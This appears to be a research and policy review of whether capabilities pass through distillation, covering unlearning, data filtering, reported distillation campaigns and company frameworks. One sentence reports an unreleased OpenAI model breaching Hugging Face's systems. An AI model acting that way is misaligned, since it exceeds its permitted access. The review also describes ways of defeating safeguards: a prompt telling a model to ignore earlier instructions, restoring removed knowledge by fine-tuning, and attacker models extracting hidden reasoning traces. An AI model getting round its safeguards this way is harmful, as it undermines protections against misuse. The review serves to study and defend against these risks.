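Training a student from random weights took as many steps as the original pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

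where $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise. The student then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it has regained at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

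They measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to the filtered one:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten subject after relearning. For example, if an unlearned model scores 80 per cent on multiplication, a filtered model 50 per cent and an UNDO model 65 per cent, the UNDO model has a robustness of one half.

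More damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more computing power. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at $\alpha = 0.2$, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was as robust as retraining a model on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power and requiring people to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

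Smaller budgets produced much less robustness. A critic in the online discussion points out that a robustness of one half took about 30 per cent of the cost of training from scratch, and calls this "brutally expensive". The researchers reply that developers probably have faster ways to distil, and that the extra cost is small for a company that was going to distil its model anyway. This reply is strongest for full distillation into a new model, where the only extra cost is the unlearning.

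### A proxy for hazardous knowledge

Removing Korean from a model has no practical use, so Lee and colleagues also used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but harmless in itself, so researchers can test unlearning in public without handling dangerous material.

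A model can beat chance on the biology questions without knowing any biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer choices alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the choices.

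Even the stricter versions test whether a model knows facts, not whether it can plan a project, use tools, interpret images or find out why an experiment failed. They could also miss much of what a teacher passes on if the student mainly learns to reason better with facts it already knows, as the students in the chemistry experiment probably did.

On WMDP the case for UNDO is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, which then relearned the biology and cybersecurity knowledge more slowly than after MaxEnt or RMU alone. But the model lost nearly 5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and other methods designed to resist relearning achieved a similar balance of safety and general ability. The researchers were limited to 300 million tokens of distillation, 0.015 per cent of the amount Google had used for pretraining, which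 was too little to repair heavier damage. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting they used for Korean and arithmetic, the MMLU score fell from 55 per cent to 25, the score expected from guessing.

The strong results come from two artificial subjects and models with at most 300 million parameters. No one appears to have published a test of full distillation from an unlearned frontier model.

### Why the student starts clean

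A student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has no access to anything else the teacher's weights could do. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by the paper's first author, explains the result this way. A network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities at once. Unlearning breaks the link between a question and its answer but leaves most of this shared structure in place, so fine-tuning only has to restore the link. A student that starts with random weights never builds the structure, because nothing in the teacher's outputs trains it to.

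If this account is right, robust unlearning may be impossible without a lot of compute, because removing an ability means rebuilding whatever it shares with other abilities. The account is an intuition backed by experiments, not a proof, and its author says that damaging the weights is necessary to remove an ability but doesn't guarantee its removal.

The explanation also implies that the unlearning step is essential. Distilling the original teacher on data without the hazardous parts is not enough, because the teacher's probabilities can reveal what the data leave out. Suppose a company has data centres in Oslo and Lyon, and a developer wants the student not to know about the one in Lyon. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions Lyon but keeps "The company has a data centre in Oslo". When predicting the last word, the teacher may give Oslo a probability of 0.5 and Lyon 0.4, and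 a student trained on those probabilities learns about both data centres.

In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, Lee and colleagues found that a student still did well on the unwanted material after they removed all of it from the distillation data. The same filtering did keep a student from learning Korean, probably because a teacher rarely predicts Korean words when it processes English text.

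*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) showed that a teacher's probabilities can pass on answers the student has no other way to find. The teacher memorised a set of random points, each given one of three random labels. A student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60 per cent of the points. It labelled about 50 per cent of the remaining points correctly, while a student trained on the labels alone got about 30 per cent right, roughly the same as guessing.

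In another experiment, small transformers learned a form of addition. Some students recovered every sum that the teacher had memorised and the researchers had withheld from the students. This required a high temperature, because at a low one the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher.

Text sampled from the teacher leaks less, and a developer can search it for the facts it wants to keep out.

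An unlearned teacher may also pass on a little of the removed knowledge to its student. A critic in the online discussion argues that RMU roughly teaches a model to produce noise when it detects unwanted material and to behave as before otherwise. If so, the teacher's outputs would still reflect that knowledge wherever it fails to detect the subject. The researchers expect that unlearning also changes the teacher's predictions on harmless text in small but important ways. Neither side had tested this.

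### How the ability can come back

The students in these experiments had learned nothing before distillation, but someone who buys a frontier model's outputs will normally use them to fine-tune an open-weight model already trained on much of the internet, including hazardous passages. In the oracle experiment, a model that already had the capability learned to behave exactly like a teacher without it, and a short round of fine-tuning brought the capability back. Removing a capability from the teacher can therefore keep such a student from gaining new knowledge, but it can't remove what the student already has.

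A student may also inherit the ability through its starting weights. Companies sometimes make a small model by pruning a large one and then using distillation to recover the lost performance. A student made this way from an unlearned teacher starts with part of the structure that unlearning did not remove, much like an UNDO model with a low $\alpha$. The developer would need to run a relearning test on the finished student to find out how much survived.

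Starting weights could also matter through subliminal learning. *Bitter Lessons* argues that a teacher's hidden traits don't reach a student that starts from different weights. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between such models, but it was usually much weaker. The teachers that passed on skills in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues could still use those skills openly, so nobody seems to have tested whether a suppressed skill can pass this way.

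The outcome also depends on whether distillation happens before or after someone restores the teacher's capability. Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can fine-tune it until the ability returns and then use it to train students. If only a prompt suppresses the ability, restoring it doesn't even require fine-tuning. *DUET* (2026) describes a model that scored 40 on questions about the Harry Potter books, 4.5 with a prompt that suppressed the subject, and 37.6 when it was then told to ignore earlier instructions. A student trained on the suppressed answers still scored low under the same attack. However, a prompt attack is much weaker than a relearning test, so the student may still have had the knowledge.

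The danger is smaller when a developer keeps the model private, because customers can't retrain it at will. To recover the capability, they would need a jailbreak or a fine-tuning service that lets them train on the removed subject.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data should solve the problem of a teacher regaining a removed capability, because a filtered teacher has much less to regain. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, a small classifier then identified which flagged documents were harmless and could be kept. This version added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training. The strictest version dropped every flagged document,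 which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the WMDP biology test that hides the alternative answers. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

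Filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) may work even better than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. Removing only the medical tokens from each document did less damage to biology than removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

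*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives reasons for caution. It also used medicine, and counted how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. It compared ordinary filtering with its own method, which also adds one step after every 50 normal training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

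| Protection | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve a lot as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, which is closer to what matters for misuse, and their models were also larger. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's results show that filtering alone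 can lose some of its effect very quickly, and that active suppression during pretraining can make the effect last about twenty times as long. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions.

Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's exclude many viral proteins. Before that study, nobody had tested how well filtering in these models holds up after retraining.

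O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle may be a lack of good training data rather than a lack of computing power, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make. A capable teacher whose safeguards fail to stop it from writing about the subject could produce such data cheaply, and an attacker could use it to teach a filtered model what its developer left out. The protection that filtering gives one model therefore depends partly on what other models will write.

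Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Someone could therefore give a filtered teacher documents and have it write explanations and exercises for a student. The added risk is limited because a person who has the documents can already read them or train the student on them directly. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but none of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

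### Harmless skills next door

Both unlearning and filtering need a boundary between what to remove and what to keep. That boundary is easy to draw between English and Korean, but not between hazardous and harmless science. A model can also sometimes infer a missing fact from related facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises common unlearning benchmarks for ignoring such inference and describes "deep unlearning", which also removes enough of the supporting knowledge that the model can no longer infer the fact.

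Cybersecurity is harder still, because attack and defence use many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed the filter. A teacher that had never seen an attack could still teach a student to find and understand software flaws.

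The same problem probably arises in chemistry. If the researchers in the chemistry experiment had used unlearning or filtering to remove the teacher's knowledge of weapons but left its general chemistry intact, the students might have gained almost as much, since they trained on harmless answers. Nobody appears to have run that comparison. A developer could prevent the gain by making the teacher worse at ordinary chemistry, but the teacher would then be much less useful to legitimate customers.

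## Are outsiders training on frontier models' outputs, and can developers prevent it?

A developer that leaves a capability in its model because legitimate customers need it can still try to control who collects the model's outputs. American AI companies and security agencies report that Chinese companies have collected model outputs on a very large scale and trained their own models on them. During 2026, developers made full reasoning traces much harder to obtain, but they still sell ordinary answers, which were enough to improve the student models in the chemistry experiment.

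### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

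Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
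| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

All the figures are minimums, and the September figures total about 190 million exchanges. Not every exchange became training text. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

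Most of the campaigns were aimed at skills with obvious commercial value, such as coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against marking schemes, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. A seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

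By Anthropic's account, only one of these campaigns targeted a hazardous skill. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber capabilities of leading American models. It started with Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Safeguards can therefore obstruct someone who wants a teacher's answers to security problems, but that person may be able to switch to a less protected teacher.

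OpenAI reported a smaller campaign that sought its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users over two days in July (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of these attempts succeeded. It stopped the campaign on 28 July, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence.

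The broadest accusation comes from a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, and allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

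### How strong is the evidence?

The agencies' account can't be right in every detail. They write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later updated both of its models, so the agencies may have meant newer versions, but that wouldn't resolve the conflict in dates. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

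These problems make the advisory weak evidence of which teacher trained which student, but they cast little doubt on the claim that distillation took place, which the companies' own reports support. Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm the claim about Kimi K3 either. Its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other information.

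Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips. There is some corroboration from OpenAI, which described similar behaviour by DeepSeek employees to a US House committee, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

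The accused companies appear to have said little in public about these figures. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. A response from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to American companies portraying it as theft and a security threat, but it does not dispute how often it happened.

It is harder to tell how much the outputs helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis of the February accusations, treats this as the central issue. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the benefit must be large. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even divided among three companies, the report argues, this would be far more than the 6.4 billion tokens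 that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

But the companies' shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek made less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The argument is much stronger for MiniMax, whose share would be at least 120 billion tokens, and for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September.

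CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for data that didn't help them. It adds that Chinese researchers have spoken of relying on shortcuts, and that China has relatively few firms selling expert-written training data. These are good reasons to think distillation helps, but they don't show how much, since the companies have other ways to improve their models, including reinforcement learning.

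### What can the suspected students do?

The clearest public result is still the Japanese evaluation of GLM-5.3, which found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled. 日本時事新聞 attributes the evaluation to Japan's AI Safety Institute. The timing fits Anthropic's claim that Zhipu had been seeking American models' cyber skills shortly before the release.

There appears to be no comparable government or independent evaluation of Kimi K3, and none of either model's biology skills or refusals. One of the main safety claims about distillation is therefore largely untested. Anthropic argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their capabilities, but neither its February post nor its September account of the campaigns gives refusal rates for those models. Researchers could measure refusals fairly easily, but the results would matter less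 for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away.

Even a thorough evaluation wouldn't show that a dangerous ability came from an American teacher. Suppose one version of a model completes 10 of 100 attack exercises and the next completes 22. The developer may have enlarged the model, added newer text to its pretraining data, run more reinforcement learning on security problems and trained it on a teacher's solutions. The test measures only the combined effect of these changes.

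To isolate the teacher's contribution, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the original model, the developer's own data, and the full set of collected outputs, and that full-scale training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing a student's strengths with the teacher's doesn't settle whether the student was trained on the teacher's outputs. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that distillation could explain this, since scientific and technical skills may be easier to copy, but that developers could also have chosen to concentrate limited resources on skills that customers will pay for.

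A teacher can also improve a student without supplying the skill directly. If Claude grades a model's attempts at security exercises, the model trains on its own solutions and may discover methods that Claude never wrote down. Its new ability would depend on Claude without being copied from it. Abilities can also pass through an intermediate model. If one Chinese company distils an American model, another can distil the first company's model and acquire abilities that came from the American one.

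Whether a model refuses harmful requests is no better as evidence of its origin. A model that answers them may have learned from a teacher's outputs without picking up the teacher's safeguards, or its developer may have given it little safety training.

The teacher's developer can investigate this more easily, because it has records of the exchanges and can train a student on similar ones. Anthropic reports finding "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also reports that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This agrees with the chemistry experiment and would extend its finding to biology. But Anthropic's account gives no scores and doesn't describe the students or any control group, so readers can't judge how large the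 effect was.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. In Anthropic's tests, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much either kind of training narrowed the gap to the teacher. OpenAI found a similar advantage for full traces on cybersecurity tests, but Javaheri and colleagues found that such an advantage can disappear after reinforcement learning.

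Researchers have found that this protection is imperfect, and OpenAI believes other companies' models share a weakness that it fixed in its own.

Developers therefore protect the hidden reasoning in several ways. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to obtain it. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check each request for such attempts. They also check each response for leaks, including any data the model sends to outside tools. The newest models also discard earlier reasoning if a customer changes the part of the conversation that produced it.

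日本時事新聞 describes a test of these defences that OpenAI published in November 2026. Six AI models acted as attackers. They had only the information an outside user would have, and could adapt to the target's replies. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| What the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
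| Reasoning behind an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning behind the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a distiller wants 800,000 traces, about as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its smaller students on R1's outputs. It would need about 3.5 million requests at a success rate of 22.9 per cent, or about 89 million at 0.9 per cent. Even 89 million requests is fewer than Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months, but the distiller would pay for tens of millions of failures and give the developer many more chances to notice it.

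The real protection could be weaker than this, because a distiller that finds a working approach can repeat it until the developer notices. Anthropic saw one company run thousands of trial requests, most of which failed, and then build a larger campaign on the successful ones. So how quickly a developer detects and closes a new leak may matter as much as the average success rate. The new defences also may not account for the whole improvement, because the target model changed between the two tests and OpenAI tested its own product.

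Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't protect its final answers, which customers pay for. A teacher model's grades and corrections are final answers too, so a company can use the model to grade and correct another model's work even if its reasoning is well hidden.

### Finding and blocking distillers

Because a single distillation request may look harmless, Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as huge volumes of requests, highly repetitive wording and a concentration on a few skills valuable in training. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and ban them all at once, because a reseller quickly replaces any account it loses. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞.

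In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent. The figure covers only hidden reasoning, and only on Anthropic's own platform. It also excludes any campaign that Anthropic failed to detect.

Developers can't see some distillation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through cloud services, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their requests or the model's answers with the developer. If a distiller divides its requests among several such services, each provider sees only part of the campaign. Bans are even less useful when a company buys old transcripts, as SenseTime did, because the people who made the requests may have been genuine customers.

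These defences work best against companies that want to improve a general-purpose model and need millions of examples. Someone who wants a single hazardous skill may need far fewer. In the chemistry experiment, about 4,000 harmless answers from a strictly filtered system were enough. A group could collect that many from a few accounts over several weeks, and its questions would resemble a chemistry student's. Account enforcement can therefore go a long way towards protecting a developer's commercial lead without doing much to prevent this kind of transfer.

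### Changing the answers

A developer can also let a suspected distiller keep querying the model but make the answers less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter" their responses in such cases.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed a way to do this without making the answers much worse for a reader. At each step, the teacher shifts some probability towards words that would be bad for a student to learn from. The developer doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. For each possible next token $v$, it computes a penalty on the student:

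$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p(v;\,\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(v;\,\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}, \qquad g=\nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

Here $\theta_P$ is the proxy's parameters, and $\ell$ is its loss on the skills the developer wants to protect. The gradient $g$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The formula compares two copies of the proxy, one nudged to be worse at these skills and one nudged to be better. If the worse copy gives token $v$ a higher probability than the better copy does, $\hat{\Delta}(v)$ is positive, and a student trained on that token will tend to move towards the worse copy.

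A small training step of size $\eta$ on token $v$ changes the proxy's loss by about $\eta\, g\cdot\nabla\log p(v;\theta_P)$. The dot product is also the rate at which $\log p(v)$ changes as the proxy's parameters move along $g$. The developer can therefore run the two nudged copies to estimate the effect for every token in the vocabulary at once, instead of trying a separate training step for each.

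The teacher then samples its next token from

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the teacher favours harmful training tokens.

Suppose the teacher would continue a solution with "add" (probability 0.6) or "combine" (probability 0.4). Training on "add" would help the student ($\hat{\Delta}=-2$), while training on "combine" would hurt it ($\hat{\Delta}=+2$). With $\lambda=0.1$ and a temperature of 1, the teacher now chooses each word about half the time. Even if a nonsensical word also had $\hat{\Delta}=+2$, its probability of 0.001 would barely change, so the text still makes sense. Over thousands of choices, these small shifts add up to a worse set of training examples.

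Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored 72 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A student trained on the teacher's ordinary answers reached 52 per cent. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4 per cent, the student reached only 40 per cent. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost as much accuracy left the student at about 52 per cent. The proxy came from a different model family than the student, so the developer didn't need to guess the student's design.

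The trade-off is less attractive on school mathematics. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that cutting the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent also cuts the teacher's by 20 per cent. Few companies would accept that loss for all their customers, though they might accept it for suspected distillers.

The original tests also assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the raw answers. Libon and colleagues found that a student did significantly better if its trainer first cleaned the collected text in ordinary ways, which requires no extra requests. They conclude that any claim that such a defence is effective must specify how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions it has and what the developer's interface allows.

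In principle, a developer could choose $\ell$ to protect against a particular hazard, for instance a loss on questions that stand in for hazardous biology. The teacher's answers on other subjects might then stay useful to legitimate trainers. Savani and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and general knowledge. A developer using it to protect against a hazard would also need to check that it didn't make the teacher's ordinary scientific answers less reliable.

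### What the defences cost

Restrictions on models' reasoning create some problems for software developers. Many programs shorten or edit long conversations to save money, and with the newest models this can cause the provider to discard the reasoning that followed. The model then has to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can produce a worse answer. Anthropic also ties reasoning to the account that produced it, so a company that moves a conversation to an unlinked account loses the reasoning. The restrictions also benefit users, because a leaked transcript doesn't expose private information in the model's reasoning.

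Anthropic reports that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. On a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean thousands of wrongly blocked requests, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 2026. OpenAI's November document gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so nobody outside the company can weigh its low extraction rates against the disruption to customers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access (Toner 2026).

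Blocking distillers also costs developers revenue. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning them away, and that their paid traffic ran to trillions of tokens. A developer that doesn't block them keeps this income, and distillers can move to whichever provider protects its models least.

Replacing full reasoning traces with summaries also makes it harder for outsiders to oversee AI agents. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the first sign of an agent going wrong often appears in its full reasoning. A customer who sees only a summary may notice the problem later, perhaps after the agent has deleted something. The developer can still read the full trace, but customers depend on the developer to watch for problems and tell them.

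Defenses against distillation can also interfere with independent evaluations, because an evaluator's requests can look like distillation. Someone testing a model for dangerous capabilities may send thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill, which is close to the pattern that Anthropic looks for. If the developer blocks the requests, the evaluator knows that the test failed, but if it silently weakens the answers, the evaluator may underestimate the model's capabilities.

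Anthropic already uses hidden measures of this kind for a related purpose. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective, without telling the user, when used to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and said that its measures against distillation would remain visible. An outside test of whether Fable 5 can automate AI research might trigger the hidden restriction, so the evaluator would need Anthropic to confirm that it was off to get a reliable result.

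## What do company frameworks and laws require today?

Company frameworks and AI laws mostly concern the model a developer wants to release: what it can do, how well its safeguards work, and whether someone could steal its weights. Google's current framework doesn't mention distillation, and OpenAI's published account of the GPT-6 Astra release reports no test of what student models could learn from it. Some laws cover student models, but mainly those that took a lot of computing power to train.

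We can find gaps in these frameworks and laws by asking whether the developer tests the model without its safeguards, whether the risk assessment covers theft of the weights, whether it covers training on the model's outputs, and whether a distilled model has to go through its own tests.

### Google's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) sets capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google first assesses the risk a model would pose without safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold, Google assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and releases the model only if its internal reviewers find that risk acceptable.

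A thief who stole a model's weights could remove the safeguards and use everything the model can do, so Google recommends a level of security for each capability threshold. At the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, the security should stop insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. A model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities would need much tighter protection.

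An outsider can also get some of the model's abilities without its safeguards by training a student on its answers, but the security levels don't address this. Google defines misuse as people using the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" to cause harm. The student is neither, since Google didn't deploy it and nobody stole it.

Under its framework, Google tries to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Google could interpret this phrase to include students, but the framework doesn't oblige it to. Its evaluators currently add scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), extra computing power and other aids. These all extend a model that is still running, whereas a student works without its teacher.

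The rules for Google's own student models are clearer, though they leave some discretion. Google must assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For a later version of the same model, Google first checks whether the capabilities have changed enough to justify another full assessment. That check takes account of the model's provenance, which could include training on a more dangerous model's outputs.

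Two versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a student trained from scratch would usually count as new. But the duty to assess new models applies only to frontier models, which Google defines partly as those with capabilities close to or above those of its other models. A small student might not qualify. Google says it may run the lighter check on such models, so a full assessment isn't guaranteed.

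Google warns that unrestricted access to a model that speeds up AI research could help an attacker make still more powerful models. It responds by protecting the model's weights. A customer with ordinary access could get some of the same help, although safeguards would limit it.

The framework also lets Google consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and sources already allow. If another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. The framework doesn't exclude students distilled from Google's models from this comparison. If a company trained a student on a Google model and published it without safeguards, Google could cite that student as a reason why its next release adds little risk, even though the student's abilities came partly from Google's earlier model.

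### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each type of danger. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a qualitatively new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

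OpenAI's framework also addresses stolen weights by requiring stronger security controls at the High capability level. It covers OpenAI's distilled models if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This rule applies to models that OpenAI trains and deploys, so it doesn't protect against student models trained by outsiders.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra in September.

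OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach.

In its governance framework, OpenAI again treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it doesn't account for abilities that might appear in a student model. OpenAI also commits to recording foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for releasing a model. An obvious example would be the discovery that cheap students could acquire the model's dangerous skills, but the document's sections on assessing and reducing risk don't mention it.

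### The release of GPT-6 Astra

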